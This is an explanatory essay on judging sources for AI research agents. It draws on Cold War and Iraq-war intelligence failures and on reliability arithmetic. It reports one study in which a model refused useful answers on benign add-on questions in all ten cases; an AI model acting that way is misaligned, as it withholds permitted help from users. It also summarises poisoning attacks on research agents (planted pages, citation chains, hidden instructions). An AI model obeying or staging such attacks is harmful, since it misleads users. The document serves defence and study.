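Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He identified the agency's best Soviet sources, and the Soviet authorities executed or imprisoned many of them. *The Central Intelligence Agency*, a chapter of an official commission's report, says that the KGB turned out to control many of the sources who came after them. Ames had also told Moscow how the CIA validated its agents, according to Risen in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, and an opponent who knows the tests can prepare a source to pass them.

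The KGB could also offer the CIA what it wanted. By 1987 the agency badly needed to know how it had lost so many sources. That year a KGB officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, offered to explain the losses, and the CIA paid him an estimated $1 million. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* cites a former CIA historian, Fischer, who believes Moscow sent Zhomov to protect Ames.

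In other cases the CIA knew or suspected that Moscow controlled its sources but did not tell the policymakers who received their sensitive reports. This was Deutch's "most troubling" finding in 1995. According to figures that Deutch released that December, cited by Risen, the CIA had sent out 35 reports from known double agents without proper warning, and another 60 from sources it had some suspicions about. Three of the 95 went to the president. The agency's rules allowed officers to circulate such reports if they labelled them clearly. Intelligence sources told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that a handful of reports officers in the Soviet Division were mostly to blame.

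It is unclear how much harm the reports did. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said they had inflated estimates of Soviet military power and may have cost billions of dollars in unnecessary weapons. Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon because of one spy's report. Deutch said the effect on weapons programs ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin". Deutch had an interest in playing down the effect, but a new weapon takes years to develop and draws on many sources, so a small effect is plausible.

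A research agent can make the same mistake within a single job. It may notice that a page looks suspicious, save a claim from it without noting the suspicion, and then state the claim as fact in its report.

### What twenty accurate reports are worth

Take a source who has made 20 reports, all of them accurate. An analyst who knows nothing else about him might begin by treating every possible reliability p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. A source with reliability p has a chance of p²⁰ of getting 20 reports right in a row. The estimate is the average of all possible values of p, weighted by that chance:

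Estimated reliability = ∫ p × p²⁰ dp ÷ ∫ p²⁰ dp = (1/22) ÷ (1/21) = 21/22 ≈ 95%

The general rule is to divide the number of accurate reports plus one by the total number of reports plus two. A source with two accurate reports out of two scores 3/4, so the rule gives less credit for a short record.

The calculation assumes that the source is equally likely to be right on every report, whatever its subject. This may be roughly true of a careful but fallible observer. If an opponent controls the source, the assumption is false and the 95% doesn't apply to report 21, because the opponent chooses when to lie and will save the lie for a report that matters.

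A made-up example shows how misleading a good record could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an opponent controls a source, and that the opponent would let it give 20 true reports before telling one lie. Suppose also that an uncontrolled source is right 95% of the time. After 20 reports, a controlled source is certain to have a perfect record, while an uncontrolled one has a probability of only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, of having one.

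Controlled, with a perfect record: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

Uncontrolled, with a perfect record: 0.95 × 0.36 ≈ 0.34

Chance that the source is controlled: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.34) ≈ 13%

The perfect record has made control more likely, because honest sources make mistakes. If an opponent controlling the source would choose report 21 for his lie, the chance that the report is true is 0.87 × 0.95, or about 83%. If he would wait until report 41, and the first 40 had all been accurate, the chance that report 41 is true would be 67%. A cleverer opponent would include a few harmless errors, and then the record would provide no evidence for or against control.

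An accurate report is more reassuring if releasing it would have harmed an opponent. The North African letter offered little reassurance because it did the British almost no harm. But suppose that one of the 20 reports revealed something an opponent would release only one time in ten, and that an honest source would have reported it anyway. The chance that an opponent controls the source drops from 13% to about 1.4%, and the chance that report 21 is true rises to 94%. An evaluator should therefore note how much each accurate report would have harmed an opponent.

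Even a record of valuable, true information doesn't prove that a source is honest. According to *Observations on Double Agent*, an article in the CIA's journal, Soviet services were willing to sacrifice valuable information to make an important double agent believable. An opponent will sacrifice more when he has more to gain from the eventual lie. For most questions that people ask a research agent, nobody stands to gain enough to spend years building up a source, so the ordinary estimate is reasonable. The agent should be more careful when a great deal of money or a military decision depends on the answer.

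### How well language models rate news outlets

A research agent rarely has 20 checked reports from a web page's author, so it usually relies on the reputation of the site's domain. Companies such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check employ people to rate news outlets against written criteria, and these ratings come close to a track record.

In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce NewsGuard's reliability ratings. They gave three models homepage text from 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rates unreliable. They were worse at recognizing reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini called a third of them unreliable.

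That error would matter a lot in ordinary use. If 90 of every 100 outlets an agent comes across are reliable, GPT-4o mini would reject about 30 of the reliable ones and about nine of the ten unreliable ones. About three-quarters of the outlets it rejected would be reliable.

The models also had trouble with sites of medium credibility, though they matched Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 90% of the sites with high or low credibility. GPT-4o mini rated 75% of the medium-credibility sites unreliable and Llama 3.1 rated 66% unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them almost evenly between reliable and unreliable. An agent needs the most help with medium-credibility sites, because the obviously bad ones are easier to avoid.

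Among sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, all three models were also more likely to call right-leaning sites unreliable than left-leaning or centrist ones. NewsGuard's ratings are human judgments, so the comparison can't show whether NewsGuard or the models were right about any particular outlet. But a user who asks an agent about a politically divisive subject could get a one-sided set of sources without knowing it.

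Loru and colleagues asked the models to explain their ratings with keywords. For unreliable sites, the models often gave "sensationalism", "bias" and "conspiracy", and picked out phrases such as "deep state" from the homepages. For reliable sites, they gave terms such as "factual reporting" and "neutral tone", and two of the models also treated "local news" as a good sign. These explanations may not reflect what influenced the ratings, but if the cues did, someone planting false information could fake them as easily as they could fake a professional design. NewsGuard also considers an outlet's editorial standards and how it corrects errors, which may not be visible on a homepage.

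These were fairly small or older models. Newer ones may do better, but they still seem to benefit from explicit standards. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues interviewed experts about how they judge sources, wrote their reasoning down as standards, and adjusted an automated judge until it reproduced the experts' ratings. The judge beat frontier models without this preparation on every measure of source quality. Most of the team works for Forum AI, which builds such judges, so the team has a commercial interest in the result. By contrast, US Army officers graded sources no better with a flow diagram. One possible reason is that Forum AI kept revising its judge against the experts' answers, whereas the officers were only given the diagram.

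### When a planter borrows a reputation

Even a perfect rating of a website would not protect an agent if strangers can write on it. Luo and colleagues' figure about a 13-word change to one page comes from a test demonstrating this problem. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) call the attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP) in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*.

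One study tested research agents on 176 questions across 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch and how to cancel a cable subscription. Sites where users create the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved. The same few pages often came up however the user phrased the question. One agent retrieved the same video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

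Zhang and colleagues used software to intercept search results on their way to the agent, without changing anything on the live web. If one of the chosen pages appeared naturally in the results, the software added a short recommendation for something that did not exist. In one example, an agent described an invented restaurant called Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" for Mexican food near Austin and cited a Reddit thread.

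According to the paper's abstract, the agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of reports cited it. The introduction instead gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that named the invented product or business when the agent had received the altered text. The detailed results fit the introduction better, and they still show a large effect from one added sentence. Co-STORM, one of the three agents, received the altered text in 60.6% of runs and named the invention in about half of those, or 30.7% of all its reports.

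In these runs the agents saw only the short extract that a search engine shows for each result, so the added sentence made up a good part of what they read. When the agents got whole Reddit threads instead, the addition was at most 4% of the text, but 30% to 53% of reports still named the invention once the agent had received it. The subject seems to have made more difference. When the invention was an alternative to a roadside-assistance service, 67% to 100% of those reports named it, compared with 0% to 30% when it was a cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more skeptical of an unknown currency.

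The researchers ran the full test only on three open-source systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), all using GPT-4o mini. They couldn't intercept searches inside OpenAI's and Google's products, so they could only count citations in those products' reports. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's product may be much less exposed to such pages, although a page can influence a report that doesn't cite it.

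After an early version of the paper came out, a Reddit community about medical supplements realized it was a target for this kind of manipulation and changed how it moderates posts. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the manipulation with 460 questions about supplements, and altering one search result led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent compound about 10% of the time.

An authority score fails here because it rates the site, not the person who wrote the claim. The Germans made a similar mistake when they trusted Garbo's sub-agents because they trusted Garbo. Zhang and colleagues found that excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, which is unsurprising because other customers are often the best source on questions such as how hard it is to cancel a subscription. Excluding those pages would also miss other material that benefits from the reputation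 of the site hosting it. Newspapers publish paid supplements and reprint press releases, and universities host students' personal pages, often under the same address as their own work.

### What to record instead of an authority score

An agent could keep the site's rating as background and record four things about the passage that contains the claim.

- **Author.** Who wrote this passage, how long has the account or byline existed, and what else has the person written? If the agent can't find out, it should record that.
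- **Edit history.** Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so an agent can find out when a sentence went in and whether other editors have changed it since. Many other sites show much less.
- **Age.** The passage may be far newer than the page. A forum thread that is seven years old can contain a comment from last week.
- **Access.** How could the writer know this? Someone who says the queue at a restaurant was long may have stood in it. The same person probably can't know that the restaurant is about to go bankrupt.

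These details change how the sources in the chemical-plant case compare. A score for authority might put the trade publication first, the local newspaper some way behind and the six-week-old website last. If the forum is famous, the comment might score well too.

| Item | Author and age | Access to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Company filing (A) | The company; the agent needs the date | Excellent, but the company may prefer not to announce a closure |
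| Press release (B) | Nobody the agent can identify; the website is six weeks old | Excellent if the company issued it, but nothing shows that it did |
| Trade-press story (C) | A staff reporter, writing after the release | None beyond the release |
| Forum comment (D) | An unknown account, writing after the release | None beyond the release |
| Local newspaper item (E) | A staff reporter; the agent needs the date | Good, since the reporter can visit the plant and talk to its workers |

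The local newspaper now looks more useful than the trade publication. The agent can also check specific facts, starting with whether the filing and the newspaper item came out after the supposed closure.

A planter can also fake some of this, for example by using an old account or claiming to work at the plant. Checking these details makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out. Luo and colleagues tested a related defense called provenance tagging, which labels material by its origin. It did not make the agent's reports worse, but a planter could get around it by putting material on several sites.

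## Tracing reports to their origin and counting the independent ones

Two websites that make the same claim are better evidence than one only if their writers learned it separately. In circular reporting, one original report reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like several reports, often without anyone intending to deceive. In November 2005 the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* drew on interviews with five German intelligence officials about an Iraqi informant. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Germans say U.S. used bad Iraq data* is a reprint of that story. An agent that counted websites would wrongly conclude that two newspapers had each interviewed five officials. The reprint mentions that the officials spoke to the Los Angeles Times, so an agent that looked for the origin would find it.

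To count the independent reports of a claim, an agent can take four steps:

1. Find the origin of each report, meaning the first person who claims to have seen the event or the document, or to have worked out the answer. The page where the agent found the claim is usually not the origin.
2. Draw the chain of who had it from whom. If a writer names nobody, mark that link as unknown instead of leaving it out.
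3. Merge all the reports that lead back to the same origin.
4. Ask whether the remaining origins could share a cause or a controller. Two people who have never met may have misread the same event, may want the same reward, or may work for the same opponent.

The agent has to trace each claim separately, because a page can mix copied claims with original ones. A trade reporter might take the news of a factory's closure from a press release but learn about the layoffs by phoning the union.

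### What a shared origin does to the odds

In the chemical-plant case, the press release (B), the trade-press story (C) and the forum comment (D) all support closure. Suppose that each would have a likelihood ratio of 4 if it stood alone. An agent that treats them as independent multiplies all three into the starting odds of 1 to 9:

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, or an 88% chance that the plant has closed

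But the story rests on the release and the comment repeats it, so there is one origin:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or a 31% chance

Both calculations use the same pages, but one agent would report that the plant has very probably closed, and the other that it is probably still open.

Many real cases fall in between, because an editor may make a phone call before printing somebody else's news. Suppose that a writer who checks for himself will report closure 80% of the time if the plant has closed and 20% of the time if it is open, which gives the likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that each of the two later writers had a 50% chance of just copying the release and otherwise checked for himself. Once the release is out, the chance that a particular writer reports closure is:

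If the plant has closed: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

If the plant is open: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

Each later report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and the three together give:

1/9 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1, or a 50% chance

| Chance that each later writer just copied | Likelihood ratio of each later report | Revised chance of closure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 88% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 67% |
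| 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 39% |
| 100% | 1 | 31% |

An agent will rarely know the chance of copying, but it can usually tell whether a story belongs near the top or the bottom of the table. A story that quotes only the release belongs at the bottom.

A shared controller does more damage than copying. Suppose that the three reports really do look independent, but that there is a 5% chance that one person planted all of them and would have done so whether or not the plant had closed. The chance of seeing all three is then:

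If the plant has closed: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.54

If the plant is open: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.058

The combined likelihood ratio falls from 64 to about 9, and the chance of closure from 88% to 51%. Under the same assumptions, ten unanimous reports would be less convincing than three, leaving the chance at only 25%. Ten honest outlets that are each right 80% of the time would all report a real closure only about one time in nine, but a planter can easily arrange for ten pages to agree. This result assumes the agent picked the ten outlets in advance. If it instead collects pages that mention a closure, it misses the outlets that reported nothing, so the agreement among the pages it finds is very weak evidence.

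The agent therefore gains more from one report with a new origin than from any number of repeats. If it found a report of closure that clearly did not come from the release, and that report also had a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds of closure would rise from 4:9 to 16:9, or a 64% chance.

### Curveball and the sources who seemed to confirm him

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities that inspectors could not find. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the American intelligence agencies, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons program. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*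 summarizes the 2005 findings of a presidential commission that examined the failure.

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, handled Curveball and passed the results of its interviews to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The BND would not let the Americans question him, telling them that he refused to speak to Americans and did not speak English. But one American from the Defense Department met him in May 2000 and noticed that his English was excellent and that he seemed to have a hangover. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the BND also refused to certify his information or give the CIA the transcripts of his interviews. The CIA therefore could not compare the reports with what he had said.

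The DIA did not try to vet Curveball itself. *CURVEBALL Background*, by the agency's director (Jacoby, 2005), describes how the DIA sent questions to Curveball's handlers and published the reports that came back. DIA officials told the commission that the agency was only a "conduit" and that judging the source was the analysts' job. But analysts at a desk could judge only whether Curveball's story was consistent and technically possible, not whether he had been where he claimed.

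After the war, investigators found evidence that contradicted Curveball's story. He had described a secret program that began at his office in 1995, but his supervisors said he had lost his job there that year. He also claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed that he was not in Iraq at the time. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. It concluded that he had probably lied to get permanent asylum and found no evidence that anyone had directed him. He was therefore a fabricator, a source who invents reports for his own reasons, rather than a controlled source.

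His German handlers later gave a different account of who was at fault, telling the Los Angeles Times that they had warned the Americans and that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. The second claim is hard to reconcile with his report of an accident during a production run. The officials spoke after the failure became public and had reason to blame Washington, so they need the same caution as any other interested source. The commission did find that the BND had privately expressed doubts about him while officially standing by him.

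Three other human sources seemed to confirm Curveball's story, with one report each:

- An asylum seeker reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological weapons. He took this back in October 2003, but the DIA never withdrew or corrected his report.
- A source whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, had brought to the DIA said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories.
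- Another source described fermentation units mounted on trucks and railway cars. The commission called him problematic too, but his details remain classified.

The estimate attributed its judgment to multiple sources, although nearly all the detail came from Curveball. His 100 reports had one origin, and each of the other sources had supplied a single report. Everyone seems to have assumed that the rest of the evidence was stronger than the part they knew. The CIA division chief responsible for contacts with the BND said one of its representatives had told him over lunch in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He thought the warning was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other sources.

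Merging reports with a common origin would have reduced the 100 reports to one but left the other three sources. They were different people, and after the war the CIA found no connection between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress. Only the fourth step would have cast doubt on the sources' agreement, because asylum seekers and exiles could all gain from telling Western governments about Iraqi weapons. People who share an incentive can tell similar false stories without any contact with each other.

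The CIA's weapons analysts also treated some evidence as corroboration when it supported only the background to the story. At a heated meeting on 19 December 2002, an operations officer argued that the supposed confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to a certain place, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She added that he could have learned some of his details from published material. The analyst defending him replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and this analyst appears to have won the argument. American contractors had built the equipment he described and found that it worked, which showed that the design was possible, but a chemical engineer could invent a workable design.

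The reasoning became fully circular in the spring of 2003, when Coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq. Curveball looked at photographs of them and identified components similar to those he had described. The CIA then cited the trailers as evidence of a hidden weapons program, but Curveball's identification could not confirm his own story. Investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to produce hydrogen.

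### The warning that one source was a fabricator

The DIA first questioned the Iraqi National Congress source in February 2002. Shortly afterwards the CIA and a foreign service judged him a fabricator, and in May the DIA issued a notice saying so but did not withdraw his report. By July analysts were using the report again, and it went into the October estimate. Secretary of State Colin Powell then relied on the report when he made the case against Iraq to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but said he hadn't realized that the passage came from this source.

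The DIA had no rule requiring a source's earlier reports to be withdrawn or marked with a warning after a fabrication notice, and its computer system did not attach the notice to those reports. Even a conscientious analyst could easily have missed the warning, because anyone opening a report had to remember that a notice existed and recognize which source the report came from, which was not always obvious. The intelligence agencies also had no system for finding which finished papers had used a given report.

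People could also have avoided some failures without any new system. Nobody at the DIA tried to validate Curveball. The official at the speech meetings had not looked up the sources in advance. Analysts who knew how much depended on one man still wrote "multiple sources".

McLaughlin (2005), a former deputy director of the CIA, made a similar point about the lunchtime warning. He argued that if a BND representative really had called Curveball a possible fabricator, somebody should have immediately issued a formal notice and withdrawn some or all of the reports, which would have made the problem "unavoidably clear to all concerned". McLaughlin had a stake in the question, because the division chief said he had warned McLaughlin in person, and McLaughlin did not remember it. He is probably right that a written notice would have reached more people than a conversation. But the other source's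 report reached the Security Council even though there was a formal notice about him, so a notice works only if it is attached to the report and to everything that relies on it.

A research agent can easily store each claim with a link to its origin and each conclusion with links to its claims. If the agent later decides that an origin is worthless, it can find and reopen every conclusion that depended on that origin. An agent that keeps only a running summary of its reading can't do this.

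### The forged Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One of them contained what the service called the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. In October 2002, a few days after the National Intelligence Estimate came out, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of documents that included the supposed agreement. The documents were forgeries, and the CIA later concluded that the three reports had been based on them. An analyst who didn't know this could easily have counted the documents as independent confirmation of the reports.

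A third government, Britain's, made a similar claim on 24 September 2002 in a paper which said that Iraq had sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". President Bush cited the British in his State of the Union address the following January. Lord Butler's inquiry later accepted that Britain had other intelligence and had not seen the forgeries when it made its assessment. But an American analyst could not have counted the British statement as a separate origin without knowing what it was based on. Intelligence services hide their sources even from allies, so two services can share one source without either realizing it.

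The forged story also partly matched what the CIA already knew. It began with a planned visit to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, and the CIA had reports from 1999 that somebody was arranging such a visit. Those reports confirmed the planned visit but not the sale, since any forger who knew about the visit could have built a false agreement around it.

The forgeries were poor. When the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, received copies, it immediately found faulty letterheads, forged signatures and incorrect titles. One document cited an outdated law. Another mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday.

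The agencies mostly failed to use the procedures they had. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned in October 2002 that the documents might not be genuine. But the CIA officers who received the documents sent no copies to headquarters, and the agency's weapons analysts did not ask for any until months later. In the meantime, the analysts answered policymakers' questions as if nobody had raised doubts. The CIA withdrew the three reports in April 2003, after the invasion had begun. That June it told its director that, without the forged documents, it no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had tried to obtain uranium abroad.

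Checking would have taken little effort, since a calendar was enough to find the wrong weekday. An agent that has the original document in its search results should open it before reading another article about it.

### Planted pages that back one another up

Research agents face opponents who can create all the apparent confirmation at once, which the CIA did not face in either case. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, used a benchmark called SearchGEO to measure how well this works. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they chose a product or service that someone planting pages might want the agent to recommend. They saved real Google results and replaced the top result, or the top three, with planted pages. Thirteen models answered each question once under each of six kinds of planting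 and once with no planted pages, which makes 308 cases per model. Another model judged whether each answer recommended the chosen product or service.

| What the planted material consisted of | Average success | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with instructions for the agent | 0.3% | 0% to 2.3% |
| Hidden text with false evidence | 2.4% | 0% to 18.2% |
| A false summary in the search results, above a neutral page | 1.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
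| One page that seemed to come from an institution | 14.2% | 0% to 27.3% |
| Three pages of different kinds that agreed without citing one another | 24.8% | 0% to 72.7% |
| An institutional page, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both | 37.2% | 0% to 75.0% |

The last condition combines borrowed authority with a chain of citations, and it was the most successful on average. Tracing the citations would have shown that the review and the forum post led back to the institutional page, so there was only one origin. Many models instead seem to have treated the citations as support. For 11 of the 13 models, the chain succeeded at least as often as the three pages that did not cite one another. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the difference was small, and Gemini 3 Flash, where the pages without citations succeeded in 73% of cases and the chain in 66%. Because the chain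 added both authority and citations, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash to separate the effect of more sources from the effect of repetition. Adding copies of the same institutional page left the success rate about the same, but adding different pages that agreed raised it from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. The position of the pages in the results had no significant effect. The model apparently gave no extra weight to plain copies, which is a crude form of merging, but it did not detect that a single author was behind three styles of writing.

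Tracing should work best against the chain of citations, because the citations show which pages depend on others. It would do less against pages that agree without citing each other, since an agent could count them as one source only if it found other evidence of a common author. Chen and colleagues recommend checking provenance and the independence of sources, but they didn't test an agent that traced origins. They tested a prompt, based on guidance from the software-security organization OWASP, that told the agent to examine and cross-check its sources. The prompt lowered the overall success rate from 31% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17% to 6% for MiniMax M2.7.

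The most resistant models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planter's choice. It flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4 mini recommended the planter's choice in only 0.8% of cases, apparently because it searched little and relied on what it already knew. That may protect it on well-known subjects but wouldn't help with recent news. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most of the three models whose searches the paper compares, almost five times per case, and the planters succeeded in 9.1% of its cases. Extra searches don't help if the agent treats every result as independent.

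An agent that treats all agreement between sources as suspect will also miss true answers that many people have confirmed. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models for add-ons to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, in ten situations. Without planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons, while GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly. With three planted pages in the results, however, GPT-5.4 mini recommended an invented add-on every time and supplied the command to install it.

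The success rates may understate the planters' influence. In the condition with the chain of citations, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the planter's choice still moved toward it by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the rates apply only once the planted pages have reached the agent, because Chen and colleagues guaranteed those pages a place in the results, which a real planter would have to earn.

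*EcoGEO* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether connecting planted pages affects an agent's recommendations when the agent chooses which pages to open. The researchers invented a product for each shopping question and placed one result about it fifth, among nine real results. With GPT-5.1 and one set of 64 questions, the agent recommended the invented product 36% of the time when there was a single page about it, 39% when there were six unconnected pages, and 67% when the pages linked to one another and agreed on the details. Connected pages produced the highest recommendation rate with all three models and both sets of questions, but sometimes by a small margin. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 64 questions, the rate was 48% for unconnected pages and 56% for connected ones, a difference of five answers. The researchers did not repeat the runs or test for statistical significance.

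The connected set also had an extra page that introduced the others, so the overall comparison does not isolate the effect of the links. Ye and colleagues tested that effect separately by making GPT-5.1 start from the introductory page, with and without links. Adding links raised the rate of recommendation from 77% to 89% on one set of questions and from 70% to 93% on the other. The agent also ran fewer searches of its own for the product. A page's links lead to evidence chosen by whoever wrote the page, so an agent that follows them to check a claim may see only the planter's material. It should run a new search instead, preferably one that leaves out the product's name, given what happened in the Apollo-9 case.

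Searching again helps less against someone who controls part of the search results. The 2026 study *Breadcrumbing Search Agents*, reviewed by Luo and colleagues, found that agents often dilute the effect of a single planted page by following up and cross-checking. The attack's success rate rose significantly when the planter could add one result to every search and make those results consistent with each other. Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure a planter's power by how many results they can insert in each round rather than in total. An agent could run important checks through a different search provider.

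Agreement among pages also has an effect when the amount of planted material stays the same. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) holds the number of planted pages constant and varies only how they present their evidence. Defenses that go by the majority of pages are weak here because a planter can supply the majority.

### What an agent can and cannot trace

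Web pages provide several clues to where a claim came from.

| Clue | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Links and credits | Whom the writer names as the source | Many writers name nobody, and a planter can cite a respectable page that doesn't contain the claim |
| Shared wording | That one text was copied from another, or both from a third | A language model can rewrite a text so that no phrase matches |
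| Dates | Which report came first, and so which could not have copied the other | Publishers can backdate pages or change the text later |
| Ownership | That apparently separate sites have one owner or operator | Owners can hide behind privacy services, and a planter can pay publishers he doesn't own |

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts. Two reporters who visit the same factory should both get its address right, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual error. If two reports on the Niger deal had both called 7 July 2000 a Wednesday, when it was a Friday, an analyst could have been fairly sure they had the same origin. Such errors can survive rewriting, because a model that changes every sentence may still keep the names, figures and dates. The agent should compare specific details as well as phrases.

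The agent can check a page's date against web archives. An archived copy proves that the page existed by the day the copy was made, whatever date the publisher has put on it, but the absence of a copy doesn't prove that the page didn't exist. Luo and colleagues recommend judging independence by time of first appearance, page histories and links between publishers. They consider these stronger evidence than the number of sites, which is what their provenance tagging counted.

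Much of the chain leaves no trace on the web. A reporter may have heard the claim in a phone call, or received an emailed release that never went online. Five experts may have attended the same briefing. Someone planting a lie can tell it to three honest journalists, who then write three original articles, worded differently, for outlets with different owners. In the Curveball case, an agent with every public document could not have learned what the BND's transcripts contained. The agent can still record such a link as unknown and do the calculation twice, once with the reports merged and once with them separate. If both results support the same conclusion, it can leave the link unresolved. If they are as far apart as 31% and 88%, the main uncertainty is whether the sources are independent, and the agent should use its remaining searches to find out.

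An agent also has to weigh its failure to find a second origin. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori et al., 2026) analyzed 13,308 public reports on cyber threats from two decades and found that different security companies' coverage typically overlaps little. In such a field, a true report will often have only one source, so a lack of confirmation is weak evidence against it. A lack of confirmation would be stronger evidence against a claim that a major airport had closed, because many people would have noticed the closure independently.

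In the chemical-plant case, the two items that might count against closure also need tracing. The company wrote the filing (A), and the local newspaper's item about hiring (E) could come from a reporter's visit or from the company's recruitment advertisement. If it came from the advertisement, A and E share an origin, the company, which may have reasons to keep a closure quiet.

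## Asking who might want to deceive, and how

Tracing a claim to its origin doesn't show whether someone invented it there. In the chemical-plant case, three pages lead back to one press release, but the agent still has to judge whether the company or someone else issued it.

American intelligence analysts learn a checklist for this kind of question. Randy Pherson, a former analyst, devised it and published it in his *Handbook of Analytic Tools & Techniques*, according to The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection*. It also appears in *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, the textbook Pherson wrote with Richards Heuer, a CIA officer known for his work on how analysts reason. The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a public manual of similar techniques, says they are meant to make an analyst's arguments, assumptions and gaps easier to see. The checklist's questions fall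 under four headings and run roughly as follows.

| Heading | Questions |
|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means (MOM) | Who would gain if the analyst believed this? How could they get it to the analyst? What would it cost them, what would they lose if caught, and could they tell whether it was working? |
| Past opposition practices (POP) | Has this opponent deceived people before? Does this case resemble those? If not, has something changed that would explain a new approach? |
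| Manipulability of sources (MOSES) | Could the opponent control or mislead the source? Does the source have direct access to the facts? Why does anyone consider the source reliable? |
| Evaluation of evidence (EVE) | Does the key evidence hold up, including any translation? Does it conflict with evidence of another kind? Is anything missing that ought to be there? |

An agent that has checked a source's record and traced its claims has already answered most of the third group of questions and part of the fourth. Those checks don't cover the questions about motive, past practice and missing evidence.

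The agent should ask about anyone who could have influenced the report, including people the page never mentions. The first group of questions in IrregularChat Wiki's *Deception Detection* is worded too narrowly because it asks about the source, such as whether the source has a reason to deceive. The trade reporter in the plant case has no reason to lie, but his story will spread a lie if the press release is false.

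Almost anyone on the web has the means and opportunity to deceive. The software behind the Apollo-9 articles, for example, was for sale on a shopping site. Motives are also common, since nearly every company has a rival, and an agent that treated a possible motive as proof would distrust most of what it read about business. It needs to know how often people with that motive act on it, and the best guide is how often they have done so before. Nobody has much to gain by inventing a library's opening hours, but false press releases are a known way to move share prices. In 2000, a man who had bet against the American company Emulex sent out a fake announcement of bad news, and the shares lost more than half their value before trading stopped.

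### Hiding the real and showing the false

The question about missing evidence matters because a deceiver usually has something to hide as well as something to show. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) uses "dissimulation" for hiding or withholding information and "simulation" for putting out wrong or misleading information. Barton Whaley, an American scholar who collected historical cases of deception, built a general theory on this distinction and developed it in *Cheating and Deception*, written with J. Bowyer Bell.

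In Whaley's scheme, a deceiver can hide a thing by making it invisible (masking), by making it look like something else (repackaging), or by surrounding it with so much confusion that nobody can pick it out (dazzling). He can show a false thing by copying a real one (mimicking), by making one up (inventing), or by drawing attention to the wrong place (decoying). The Apollo-9 is an example of inventing, and the plant's press release is an example of mimicking if someone other than the company wrote it.

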